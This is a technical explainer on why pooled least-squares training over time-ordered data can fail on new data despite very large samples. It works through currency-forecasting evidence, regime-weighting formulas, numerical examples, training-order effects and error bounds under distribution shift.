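# Pooled Training on Time-Ordered Data: Why Very Large Samples Do Not Prevent Failure on New Data

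## Half a million observations, sixty parameters and a forecast that failed

Pooled training fits one predictive model to the data from all periods together, choosing the parameters that minimize the average error over all observations. Machine-learning researchers also call it empirical risk minimization (ERM). It is a natural way to build a forecast from a long record, and it works well when one unchanging process produced the whole record. If the process changes, even a model trained on a very large sample can fit some periods well and others badly, and do worst on data that arrive after the fitting.

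Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015), in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*, give an example from currency trading. They took minute-by-minute prices of twelve futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now) on currencies, equities and commodities, covering ten years after 2000. They used these to forecast the euro-dollar exchange rate's return (roughly, its percentage change) over the next minute. The inputs were the returns of all twelve instruments in each of the past five minutes. The model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the products, so it has 60 coefficients. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimated them by least squares, which minimizes the average squared error, on the first two-thirds of the record, more than half a million observations. They then tested the model out of sample, meaning on data not used in the fitting, by applying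 it to the remaining third, which came from later dates.

To follow the quality of the forecasts through time, they plotted a cumulative gain. Write Yᵢ for the actual return in minute i and Ŷᵢ for the forecast, with both centered on zero and the forecasts rescaled so that their average square is 1. The gain up to minute t is then the running sum

G(t) = Y₁Ŷ₁ + Y₂Ŷ₂ + … + YₜŶₜ

Each minute adds to the sum if forecast and outcome have the same sign and subtracts from it if they have opposite signs. Big moves count for more than small ones. The slope of the curve matters more than its height. A steady climb means that the forecasts are about equally good throughout, a level stretch means that they are unrelated to the outcomes, and a falling stretch means that they had the wrong sign on balance. Meinshausen and Bühlmann drew their panels so that the same strength of effect gives the same slope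 in each, which lets readers compare training and test data by eye.

On the training data, the least-squares curve climbs steeply at first and then becomes much flatter. The gains on the test data are far weaker than over the training period as a whole. A single accuracy figure for the training data would have hidden the flattening, because the early gains are large enough to keep the average high.

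Meinshausen and Bühlmann fitted a second estimator to the same observations, again with 60 coefficients, chosen to perform as well as possible in the worst of three equal blocks of consecutive minutes. Although they set the block boundaries rather arbitrarily, this estimator performed evenly across the training period and did about as well on the test data. One exchange rate and one split of the record are little evidence of how often failures like the first estimator's occur, but they show that half a million observations don't guarantee that a small model will predict well on new data.

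### Two senses of overfitting

In the textbook account, a model overfits when it has too many parameters for the data. A curve with ten free parameters can pass exactly through ten points, but it will predict an eleventh poorly because it has also fitted the random errors in the first ten. The usual remedies are more observations or fewer parameters.

Neither shortage is present here. The euro-dollar model has more than 8,000 observations per coefficient, while a common rule of thumb in medical statistics is about ten events per coefficient. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) studies the extra prediction error that least squares incurs because it estimates its coefficients from a finite sample. For independent observations from one fixed distribution, and with many more observations than coefficients, this extra error is close to σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance,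 d the number of coefficients and n the number of observations. With d = 60 and n = 500,000, it is 0.012% of the noise variance.

The estimation error in Mourtada's formula is tiny, but so is the predictable part of a one-minute return, so the two need to be compared. Chinco, Clark-Joseph and Ye (2017), in *Sparse Signals in the Cross-Section of Returns*, forecast one-minute returns of New York-listed stocks from 2005 to 2012. They used the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero, and it raised the share of variance explained out of sample by at least 1.2 percentage points over a standard benchmark. That gain is a hundred times the estimation error. If the euro-dollar signal were ten times weaker than the stock signal, estimation error would still offset only about a tenth of it. Minutes of trading are not independent draws, so the true error is probably higher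 than the formula gives, but it would have to be many times higher to account for the result.

The shape of the curve is also evidence that the model did not merely fit noise. Noise is present in every minute of the training period, so a model that had only fitted noise should show false gains throughout the training data, roughly in proportion to the volatility of each stretch, and then a sudden drop at the boundary with the test data. In the euro-dollar example, the gains had already faded well before that boundary. The second estimator provides further evidence because it still performed well on the test data, although it has just as many coefficients and Meinshausen and Bühlmann computed it without penalizing their size.

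They nevertheless call the least-squares result overfitting and attribute it to shifts in the underlying distributions. The word therefore covers two different failures. A model can fit noise, meaning chance patterns in the sample, or it can fit a real relation that held only in some periods and then be wrongly applied to others. Collecting more data from the same years fixes only the first failure.

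Chinco and colleagues describe a real but short-lived relation. For 50 minutes on October 6, 2010, the recent returns of Family Dollar, a chain of discount stores, significantly predicted the returns of a fifth of the oil-and-gas industry. Two findings suggest this was more than coincidence. Forecasts built on predictors of this kind did better out of sample, and the stocks the LASSO picked tended to have news about their business. Fewer than 5% of the chosen predictors stayed in use for more than 15 minutes in a row. An analyst who estimated one fixed coefficient for Family Dollar over ten years would mix those 50 minutes with many others in which the relation may have been absent or reversed.

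In a companion paper, *Magging*, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014) point out that methods that weight all data points equally can go wrong when strong effects are present in only small parts of the data. These effects shift the pooled coefficients, which then apply to every period, including those where the effects do not exist.

The possible causes are easier to separate in image recognition, although the change there does not come from time. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labeled pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Random variation in which pictures were drawn could not explain the drop, since with 10,000 pictures it moves accuracy by about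 one point either way. A common suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted models to the old test sets. In that case, the later, more heavily tuned models should have gained little or nothing on the new pictures, but each point of accuracy gained on the old sets came with more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop came mainly from a difference in distribution, with the new pictures slightly harder than the old. A drop in performance on new data therefore does not by itself show that a model has fitted noise.

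Meinshausen and Bühlmann do not explain why the early relation in the euro-dollar data faded. One possible cause is the spread of computer trading. In *Rise of the Machines*, Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues (2014) found that algorithmic trading reduced the autocorrelation of high-frequency currency returns, which is the degree to which one return predicts the next. Their data covered three currency pairs, including the euro-dollar, from September 2003 to December 2007, which overlaps the decade in the forecasting example. If trading programs were removing the patterns captured by the 60 coefficients, the gains would shrink much as they did. This remains a conjecture, because the currency study did not examine the forecasting model.

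### The vocabulary of change

Suppose the owner of an ice-cream kiosk forecasts each day's sales from the temperature. Pooled training would mean fitting one line to ten summers of sales at once. A distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces the data the model is later used on. Moving the kiosk from a business district to a beach would cause one. Data are non-stationary when their distribution changes over time, as the kiosk's sales would if the town grew every year. A regime is a period in which the relation between inputs and outcome stays roughly constant. If a rival opened across the street in the sixth summer, the periods before and after the opening would be separate regimes.

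Two kinds of shift damage a model in different ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes, but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. A heat wave brings more days at 30 degrees, but cone sales on a 30-degree day stay the same. Under concept shift, the relation changes. Once the rival has opened, cone sales on a 30-degree day may be only half what they were. In *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026) list sensor replacement and seasonal changes among the causes of covariate shift in measured time series, and outside interventions and regime changes among the causes of concept shift.

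Real data usually combine the two kinds of shift. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) models a shift as a combination of random, unpredictable changes that affect both inputs and outcomes. The euro-dollar failure looks mostly like concept shift, with the same five minutes of returns followed by a different return in the sixth. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theory assumes this kind of shift, since only the coefficients vary in their model and the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The plot alone does not establish that the currency data shifted this way.

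Explained variance is the amount by which a model lowers the mean squared error compared with always predicting the average. If the kiosk owner gets a mean squared error of 400 by guessing the average every day, and the temperature line lowers it to 300, the explained variance is 100, or 25% of the total. If the line's error later rises to 450 while the constant guess still gives 400, the explained variance is −50, and the owner would predict better by guessing the average.

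This is a stricter standard than the cumulative gain, because it also penalizes forecasts of the wrong size. Take outcomes with a variance of 1, and let the model's actual forecasts be c times the rescaled forecasts in the plot. In a period where the gain curve has slope s per observation, and where the forecasts vary as much as they do overall, the explained variance works out as

E[Y²] − E[(Y − cŶ)²] = 2cs − c²

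Suppose the slope is 0.2 in the first half of the training data and 0 in the second. Least squares on the pooled data sets c to the average slope, 0.1. The explained variance is then 0.04 − 0.01 = 3% in the first half and −1% in the second. The average is 1%, which would be a modest success for minute returns. So a flat stretch of the gain curve is worse than it looks, because the model keeps making forecasts at a size justified by the early period, and these add error on average.

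### Four positions on old data

The same problem occurs outside finance and in large models. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) cites large benchmarks on which even high-capacity models did substantially worse on samples from later dates. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) warn in *Drift Happens* that a model can pass the usual check, scoring well on held-out data from its training period, and still fail on future data, because a random sample of the old years shares whatever was peculiar to them.

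Analysts disagree about what to do with old data when the process may have changed. Some keep all of it and refit as new observations arrive. Holzinger and Colletti treat this as the realistic practice because, in their view, old data still hold information and a smaller sample brings more noise. Others give older observations less weight or fit only a recent window, as Chinco and colleagues did with 30-minute windows. Still others model the regimes, estimating when the relation changed or how it drifts, so that each period has its own coefficients. Meinshausen and Bühlmann optimize for the worst period, accepting a poorer average fit to get a single model that works in every part of the record.

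## How a pooled fit serves some periods at the expense of others

Pooled least squares will fit one period worse if that improves the fit in another by more. With a single input, the resulting fit is simple enough to derive by hand.

Suppose that in regime g the outcome is Y = b_g·X + noise. The input X averages zero in every regime, but the slope b_g differs from one regime to the next. Regime g has n_g observations, and its input has variance v_g. A model with one slope β for the whole record misses the predictable part of the outcome by (b_g − β)X, so its mean squared error in that regime is v_g(b_g − β)² plus the noise variance. Pooled training picks the β that minimizes the total over all observations:

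n₁v₁(b₁ − β)² + n₂v₂(b₂ − β)² + … + a noise term that does not depend on β

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β_pool = (n₁v₁b₁ + n₂v₂b₂ + …) / (n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + …)

The pooled slope is a weighted average of the regime slopes, where each regime's weight is its number of observations times its input variance. Input variance matters because a wrong slope produces small errors when the input is near zero and large errors when it is far from zero. The weights don't depend on noise variance, so a turbulent regime, in which input and noise both vary widely, gets more weight for its input variance with no reduction for its noise.

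Econometricians have long known a more general version of this result. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (Juodis and Weidner, 2026) traces it to a 1998 paper by Joshua Angrist. The weights are never negative, so the pooled slope lies between the smallest and the largest regime slope. Juodis and Weidner measure the input's variance around each group's mean, which amounts to giving every regime its own intercept. If a model has only one intercept and the input's average level drifts between regimes, the drift also affects the slope.

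### A strong early regime and a weak late one

Suppose the early regime has a slope of 0.5 and an input variance of 4, and the late regime has a slope of 0.1 and an input variance of 1. Each regime has 300,000 observations and a noise variance of 1. The early regime then gets four-fifths of the weight, so the pooled slope is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

The explained variance of a slope β in a regime with slope b and input variance v is v(2βb − β²). For several choices of β it comes to:

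| Slope used | Explained variance, early | Explained variance, late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (true late slope) | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.185 |
| 0.20 | 0.640 | 0.000 | 0.320 |
| 0.30 | 0.840 | −0.030 | 0.405 |
| 0.42 (pooled) | 0.974 | −0.092 | 0.441 |
| 0.50 (true early slope) | 1.000 | −0.150 | 0.425 |

The pooled model scores 0.97 out of a possible 1.00 in the early regime. In the late regime it scores −0.09, where the best possible score is 0.01, so a constant forecast would beat it. The relation has the same sign in both regimes, so the late forecasts have the right sign on average, but they are about four times too large. Any slope more than twice the true one does worse than a slope of zero. Sampling error contributes almost nothing to this failure, because with 600,000 observations the standard error of the pooled slope is below 0.001.

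The table also shows why least squares gives a slope of 0.42. Raising the slope from 0.20 to 0.42 worsens the fit by 0.09 in the late regime and improves it by 0.33 in the early one. At 0.42, a further small increase would worsen the late fit as much as it improved the early fit, so there would be no net gain.

The overall score would hide this failure, as it would in the euro-dollar example. The outcome's variance is 2 in the early regime and 1.01 in the late one, for an average of 1.505. The pooled model explains 0.441 of that, or 29%. If the future resembles the late regime, the same model will score about −9%.

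Changing one feature of the example at a time shows how much each contributes. If both regimes had an input variance of 1, the pooled slope would be 0.30 and the late explained variance −0.03, so a difference in signal strength is enough to make the model fail in the late regime. With an early slope of 1.0 instead of 0.5, the pooled slope would be 0.82 and the late explained variance −0.51, even though the early regime's weight would be the same. Lengthening the late regime offsets the early regime's influence only slowly. In the original example, the late regime would need 3.6 million observations, twelve times as many as the early one, to bring the pooled slope down to 0.20, where the model only ties with a constant forecast in the late regime.

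Dividing each regime's input by its own standard deviation makes the input variances equal, but in this example it worsens the pooled fit in the late regime. One unit of the rescaled input represents twice as much movement in the early regime as in the late one, so the early slope becomes 1.0 while the late slope stays at 0.1. The pooled slope is then 0.55, and the late explained variance falls to −0.19.

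A pooled model can fit some periods well by luck. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026), which concerns estimates of policy effects across groups, gives the pooled estimate's error for a group as the weighted average of all the groups' effects minus that group's own effect. This error does not shrink as the sample grows, but it is zero for a group whose effect happens to equal that average. Similarly, if the example included a middle regime with a slope of 0.42, the pooled model would fit it perfectly. A good score in one period is therefore weak evidence that the model has found a lasting relation.

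### Several inputs

With more than one input, each regime's weight becomes a matrix containing the variances of the inputs and the correlations between them. The pooled coefficient of a single input can then fall outside the range of its values in the separate regimes. For this reason, Juodis and Weidner interpret the pooled coefficient as a weighted average only when there is a single input. They also cite work on "contamination bias", in which one input's coefficient includes part of another input's effect.

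Pooled least squares can give an input a nonzero coefficient even when that input has no effect in any regime. Suppose there are two regimes of equal length and two inputs, each with a variance of 1. In the first regime, the inputs have a correlation of 0.8, and only the second input matters, with a coefficient of 1. In the second regime, the inputs are uncorrelated and neither matters. The pooled fit gives the second input a coefficient of 0.40 and the first a coefficient of 0.24. Because the inputs are correlated in the first regime, the first can partly substitute for the second there, and splitting the coefficient between them reduces the error in the second regime, where both coefficients should be zero. This can happen to many coefficients in a model with as many inputs as the euro-dollar forecast.

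This complication does not arise in the model of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, where the input distribution stays fixed, so the pooled coefficients are the plain average of the true coefficients over the record. Their illustration has two independent inputs, each with a variance of 1, and true coefficients (1, h). The first never changes, while h is spread evenly between 6 and −4 and falls steadily through the record. The average of h is 1, so the pooled answer is (1, 1). Its explained variance at any moment is

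2(1·1 + 1·h) − (1² + 1²) = 2h

That averages 2 over the record, but it falls from 12 at the start to −8 at the end. It is negative for the last 40% of the observations, even though the outcome is highly predictable at the end, where the right coefficients would explain 17.

The cumulative gain curve gives a later warning. Its slope is (1 + h)/√2, so it rises until h reaches −1, 70% of the way through the record, and then falls by about 18% of its peak. For the tenth of the record in which h lies between 0 and −1, the forecasts are worse than a constant but still positively correlated with the outcomes. Dropping the second input, which is also the solution of Meinshausen and Bühlmann's worst-period criterion, would have held the explained variance at 1 throughout.

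In the two-regime example, the relation weakens and the model overstates it. In the (1, h) example, one part of the relation reverses, and by the end the error from that part outweighs the stable part's contribution.

### Why calendar order does not matter to least squares

Pooled training does not favor earlier data, even though the early data dominate the fit in both examples. The total squared error is a sum, so it doesn't depend on the order of the observations. In the two-regime example, the slope would still be 0.42 if the 600,000 observations were shuffled or if the strong regime came second. In the second case, the model would look excellent on recent data. Reversing the (1, h) record would leave the coefficients at (1, 1), but the explained variance would rise from −8 to 12.

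An early period can dominate a fully minimized least-squares fit only by having more observations, more variable inputs or a stronger signal. The early gains in the euro-dollar example therefore need an explanation of this kind, and the age of the data isn't one. Two plausible explanations are a crisis, which raises the variance of returns, and a pattern that traders have not yet exploited, which gives a strong signal. Either could occur as easily late in a record as early.

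### Early stopping

Many models, including nearly all neural networks, instead get their parameters from gradient descent. It starts from some initial values and takes many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If training stops before the error reaches its minimum, the result depends on which parts of the data the model fits first.

For least squares, the effect of stopping training early can be calculated exactly. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps, starting from coefficients of zero. After training time t, the model has fitted a share 1 − exp(−ts) of the full least-squares solution along a direction in which the inputs have variance s. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 4 and 1, the first coefficient reaches 86% of its final value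 by t = 0.5 and the second reaches 39%. By t = 1, they reach 98% and 63%. If the first input carried the relation of a volatile period and the second that of a calm one, a model stopped at t = 0.5 would have learned most of the volatile period's relation but less than half of the calm period's. Training to the end removes this difference and leaves only the weighting of the pooled formula.

Early stopping can also help. It acts much like ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients to limit the fitting of noise. Ali and colleagues proved that the estimation error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a matching penalty. In the two-regime example, which has only one input, stopping early shrinks the slope from 0.42 toward zero, which would help in the late regime.

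The same exponential filter appears in *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026), which covers models with infinitely many features. The stopping time again controls which directions the model fits. In *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, Wang and Pehlevan (2025) found a similar rule in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A pattern with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn. Their experiments confirmed the rule in fully connected networks, but the effect was weaker in convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches and learned many patterns at nearly the same time.

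*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the problem of regimes because its data contain groups that follow different rules. It analyzes a linear classifier trained on examples from two groups in random order. When both groups center on the same point, the classifier first improves faster on the group with more variable inputs, regardless of group size. Later it aligns better with the group with the larger product of size and standard deviation. This fits the pooled formula. Because the outcomes are only +1 or −1, the best linear slope within a group shrinks as its inputs spread out, so size times variance times slope reduces to size times standard deviation.

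They then trained a small neural network to detect whether handwritten digits had been rotated. One group made up a tenth of the data but had five times the contrast. The network did better on this small group at first and on the large group later. On CIFAR-10 pictures, changing the groups' relative sizes made almost no difference until late in training. Stopping such a network's training early could therefore produce a model that fits a small, volatile part of the record, even though full training would have produced one that fits the larger part.

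### The order in which a model sees the data

In all of these cases the model sees the data either all at once or in random order. Training on the data in date order adds a separate effect, and its direction depends on the size of the training steps, known as the learning rate.

Suppose an analyst passes once through the two-regime record in date order and adjusts the slope a little after each observation. With a constant learning rate of 0.001, the slope settles near 0.5 in the early regime. In the late regime, its distance from 0.1 halves about every 700 observations, so it ends near 0.1 and no longer fits the early regime. If the rate has instead dropped to one millionth by the time the late regime starts, 300,000 late observations move the slope only to about 0.40, which is still much closer to the early regime's slope than to the late one's.

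Something similar happens in language models. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs in which a model first learned from general web text and then received a fixed quantity of specialized text, mostly mathematics. When the learning rate fell throughout the second stage, the final model fit the mathematics better if it was mixed in earlier than if it was all saved for the end. Data that arrived after the rate had fallen had less influence. With a constant learning rate, saving the mathematics for the end worked better. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the new material arrived and lowering it only over the last 10 to 40% of the remaining training.

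*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested the effect of order alone by training language models on the same records either by date or shuffled. The records were yearly entries from 2000 to 2024 for 25,000 invented people, whose employers changed often and whose birthdays stayed the same. The models trained by date did best on the latest period and quickly forgot earlier ones, while the shuffled models did well on all years. The shuffled models were not forced into a compromise like the slope of 0.42, because the records carried dates and a model could store a different employer for each year. Shuffling also encouraged models to use the dates, since records that arrive in date order come from neighboring years and usually list the same employer for a person, so the date adds almost nothing to the prediction. The date-ordered models' one advantage was that they needed 27 to 58%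 fewer training steps to absorb a new fact.

Early data can also do lasting damage. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image classifiers on random labels and then mostly on correct ones. Even after long training, these networks did worse than others of the same size that had begun with correct labels. The gap almost vanished in sufficiently large networks, which relied less on the units that the random labels had shaped. Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The first half of training used either English or other material, such as code or Finnish, and the second half used mostly English. At all three sizes, the models that began with other material fitted English worse. This result is harder to attribute to order, because the models that began with English saw more than twice as much of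 it in total. Harwani and Zheng judge that training largely converged in each half, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Shuffling the data afterward may not completely erase the effect of the earlier training order. In *Fresh in memory* (2025), a language model was trained on six datasets one after another, and its internal activations still reflected their order after 30 further passes over mixed data. This does not show that the order made the model's predictions worse.

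*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier results on ordering text by difficulty as mixed. In its own comparison, models went through the same broad phases of learning whether they received the same text in random order or in one of three difficulty orders. One difficulty order raised accuracy, and reversing it lost much of the gain. These experiments sorted text by features such as word frequency, so they don't test what happens when the relation itself changes over time.

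## Which errors more observations remove and which they leave

In the two-regime example, the standard error of the pooled slope is about 0.0009. Ten times as many observations from the same two regimes would cut it to about 0.0003, but the pooled slope would stay at 0.42, no closer to the late regime's slope of 0.1.

### From two regimes to many

Suppose a record contains G regimes with n observations each. The input has variance 1 in every regime, and the noise has variance σ². Each regime's slope is an independent draw from a distribution with mean m and variance τ². An analyst fits one slope to the whole record and uses it in a new regime, whose slope is independently drawn from the same distribution.

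All regimes have equal weight here, so the pooled slope is the plain average of the G old slopes plus a sampling error with variance σ²/(Gn). The new slope differs from m, with variance τ². The average of the old slopes also differs from m, with variance τ²/G. These two deviations and the sampling error are independent, so their variances add up to the expected squared miss:

E[(b_new − β_pool)²] = τ²(1 + 1/G) + σ²/(Gn)

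Only the second term falls as n grows. With τ² = 0.04, σ² = 1 and ten regimes of 60,000 observations each (600,000 in all, as before), the first term is 0.044 and the second is about 0.000002. Even an unlimited sample from the same ten regimes would leave the error almost unchanged.

The usual standard error, 0.0013, does not reflect this. It measures how precisely the data determine the average slope of these ten regimes. As a standard error for m, the average slope over all regimes that might occur, it is about fifty times too small. For estimating m, the analyst has only ten observations, one slope per regime, and the average of ten draws with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.063.

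The explained variance in the new regime follows from the same quantities. For large n, its expected value is

m² − τ²/G

If the analyst knew the new regime's slope, it would be m² + τ². With m = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Regimes in the record | Expected squared miss | Expected explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 | −0.030 |
| 3 | 0.053 | −0.003 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.006 |
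| 30 | 0.041 | 0.009 |
| Unlimited | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| New slope known | 0.000 | 0.050 |

With three regimes, the pooled model does worse on average than a constant forecast, and with ten it does better. The break-even point is τ²/m², here four regimes. These results are averages over all possible histories, so a particular record of three regimes can still produce a good model. Even with an unlimited number of old regimes, the pooled model captures only a fifth of the explainable variance. The rest depends on how the new regime differs from the average one, and in this setup the old data contain no information about that.

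Shrinking the pooled slope could in principle avoid the loss with few regimes. Multiplying the slope by m²/(m² + τ²/G) changes the expected −0.003 for three regimes to 0.004. But the analyst would need to know m and τ², and neither can be estimated well from three regimes. Analysts commonly choose how much to shrink a model by testing it on randomly held-out observations. That would not help here, because those observations come from the same three regimes and the unshrunk slope fits them almost perfectly on average.

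Regimes with unequal weights are equivalent to a smaller number of equal regimes. If regime g has a share w_g of the total weight, and the weights are unrelated to the slopes, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/G in the formulas. The two regimes in the two-regime example, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, are equivalent to about one and a half equal regimes. Extra observations can therefore make predictions worse. If one of the ten regimes in the table grew to ten times its length, the record would grow from 600,000 observations to 1.14 million, but it would be equivalent to only 3.3 equal regimes, and the expected explained variance would drop from 0.006 to −0.002.

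These results assume that the order of the regimes carries no information. Under that assumption, pooling more regimes of equal length always lowers the expected squared miss, which is 0.080 for an analyst who fits only the latest regime and 0.044 for one who fits all ten. Pooling more regimes raises the error instead if each regime's slope equals the previous one plus an independent change with variance ω². Ignoring sampling error, the expected squared miss is then ω² for the latest regime alone, 3.85ω² for ten pooled regimes and about 34ω² for a hundred. Whether old regimes reduce the error or add to it therefore depends on how the relation changes, which cannot be determined from the number of observations.

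### Thousands of series on the same dates

Many datasets are large because they cover many series. A file of daily returns for 1,000 stocks over ten years has about 2.5 million rows. But if a crisis or policy change alters the relation between predictors and returns for all stocks at once, those rows contain no more regimes than a single stock's history.

Suppose a share ρ of the variance τ² is common to all series in a regime, and the rest is independent from one series to another and from one regime to the next. With S series, the 1/G in the formulas becomes

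(ρ + (1 − ρ)/S) / G

With ten regimes, 1,000 series and half the variance in common, this equals 0.05, the same as for a single series with twenty regimes, so the 1,000 series double the effective number of regimes. They would add none if all the variance were in common. The effective number would approach 10,000 only if the series changed independently of each other.

Sampling more often has the same limitation. The half million minutes in the euro-dollar training data span less than seven years, and recording prices every second would multiply the observations by sixty without lengthening that period. Observing more regimes requires data from a longer period, or from additional series whose relations change for unrelated reasons.

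### An error bound for other models

The formulas above hold for a straight line with one input. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, which they revised in August 2026, prove a bound that covers many kinds of model and almost any pattern of change. Their model minimizes the average squared error over the last k periods. The bound limits its excess error in the present period, meaning its mean squared error minus that of the best possible forecast. With probability at least 1 − δ,

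excess error ≤ C × [ A + M²(r + log(1/δ)/N) + M²V ]

Here C is an unspecified constant, N is the number of training observations, and M is an upper bound on the absolute values of outcomes and forecasts.

A is the misspecification error, the excess error of the best model of the chosen type. If the true relation is curved and the analyst fits straight lines, A stays positive no matter how much data there is.

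The middle term is the estimation error. The quantity r measures how easily models of the chosen type can fit random noise in a sample of this size. For a linear model with d coefficients, r is at most a constant times d/N, the same ratio as in Mourtada's formula. More flexible models need more data. For one class of smooth curves that Capponi and colleagues consider, r falls as N to the power −2/3, so halving it takes 2.8 times as many observations instead of twice as many.

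V is the largest total variation distance between the present distribution and that of any period in the training window. Total variation distance is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. N is not part of the definition, so adding observations from the same periods leaves V unchanged. Extending the window further back can raise V but cannot lower it, because the maximum then covers more periods.

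In the theorem, a period's observations can be many readings of one asset or the returns of many assets on the same date. In both cases, adding more observations to a period raises N but does not change V, which agrees with the calculation for many series.

The proof uses the fact that no squared error can exceed 4M². If the old and new distributions are at distance V, a model's average error therefore differs between them by at most 4M²V, so a model that looks good on the old distribution can be worse on the new one by up to that amount.

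A refined version of the bound replaces the distance with separate terms for concept shift and covariate shift. The concept-shift term is the mean squared difference between the best forecasts of the past and present periods, averaged over present inputs. In the two-regime example, this term would be (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16 if the future resembled the late regime. The pooled slope's actual excess error in that case is (0.42 − 0.1)², or about 0.10. The covariate-shift term measures how much a model's average squared distance from the best forecast can differ between past and present inputs. Capponi and colleagues expect this term to matter most for models with many inputs, because the present may then contain input combinations that rarely occurred before.

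### The lower bound, and what it leaves open

Capponi and colleagues prove that no estimation method can avoid the error due to V in every case. For any method, there is at least one history whose periods all lie within distance V of the present and for which the method's expected excess error is at least a constant times V.

The proof uses two worlds with identical pasts. The input takes a common value with probability 1 − p and a rare value with probability p, where p is the smaller of V and one quarter. In the past, the outcome was always 0. In the present, the outcome is still 0 at the common value, but at the rare value it is +1 in one world and −1 in the other. In both worlds, the present is at distance p from the past.

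The training data are the same in both worlds, so any given method makes the same forecast for the rare input in both. The squared error of that forecast is at least 1 in one of the worlds. Since the rare input occurs with probability p, the mean squared error in that world is at least p, which is never less than V/4. Forecasting 0 gives the smallest worst-case error, which is p in both worlds. Even a billion past observations would not lower this bound, because none of them gives any information about the sign of the new outcome.

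The full lower bound also includes the misspecification error and a 1/N term, so it has the same three parts as the upper bound. The two bounds match most closely for V. The estimation term in the lower bound does not include the number of coefficients, so the bounds do not determine how much estimation error a complicated model must have.

The worst-case lower bound shows that some history at distance V produces an error as large as stated, but the error in a given dataset may be much smaller. Suppose only the noise changes, with its standard deviation doubling from 1 to 2 while the slope stays the same. If the noise is normally distributed, the total variation distance is 0.32, which is large given that the maximum is 1. But the old slope is still exactly right, so pooling adds no error beyond estimation error. The refined bound reflects this, because both of its shift terms are zero.

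Small slope changes are also less harmful than one would expect from the distance. With normally distributed input and noise, each of variance 1, a slope change of 0.2 produces a distance of about 0.064, and using the old slope adds 0.04 to the mean squared error. Reducing the change to 0.02 cuts the distance tenfold, to about 0.0064, but cuts the added error a hundredfold, to 0.0004. The two-worlds proof relies on putting the whole change in a rare input where the outcome changes by a large amount.

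The upper bound can also overstate the harm, because it uses the worst period in the window regardless of that period's length. Suppose nine of ten equally long regimes have the present slope of 0.1 and the other has a slope of 0.5. The concept-shift term is 0.16, the same as if the whole record came from the regime with slope 0.5. The pooled slope is 0.14, so its actual excess error is 0.0016, a hundredth of the concept-shift term.

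The analyst also cannot compute V when it is needed, because V compares the past with a present that has not yet been observed. Capponi and colleagues present the bound as a theoretical result that does not itself identify the best model or window. The bound assumes that observations are independent within and between periods, although they show that it still holds when an underlying state of the market links the periods, conditional on that state. The two bounds do establish that sample size alone cannot provide a general guarantee.

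### The worth of old data, measured in new data

In the example with ten regimes, the 600,000 old observations estimate the new regime's slope about as accurately as 23 observations from the new regime would. A slope estimated from n₀ new observations alone has an expected squared error of σ²/n₀, which matches the old data's 0.044 when n₀ = 23. Data from an unlimited number of old regimes would be equivalent to σ²/τ² = 25 new observations. This number depends heavily on how much the slopes vary. If their standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.2, it would be 2,500, and that many new observations could take a long time to collect.

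Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2020) proved in *Time and the Value of Data* that if the distribution has changed, a model trained on unlimited old data predicts no better than one trained on some limited amount of current data. They were studying whether a company's stock of old data protects it from competitors.

Their argument concerns models that learn a probability distribution, such as language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. With unlimited old data, the model converges to the old distribution. Its loss on current data is then

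H(P₀) + KL(P₀ ‖ P_old)

H(P₀) is the entropy of the current distribution, the part of the loss that no model can avoid. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using the old distribution in place of the current one, and it is positive whenever the two differ. The loss of a model trained on current data falls toward H(P₀) as its sample grows, so at some finite sample size it drops below the limiting loss of the model trained on old data.

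Valavi and colleagues define the equivalent size of an old dataset as the amount of current data that gives the same loss. This size stays finite however large the old dataset becomes, so a fixed discount for age cannot be right at every size. Counting seven-year-old text at half its volume, for instance, would give an infinite archive an infinite equivalent size. The theorem extends to archives from many periods, because a mixture of past distributions will generally differ from the current one. It applies less strongly to a model that can use dates to tell the periods apart. Valavi and colleagues considered using dates this way but thought it often impractical, since no archive shows which new products or events will come next.

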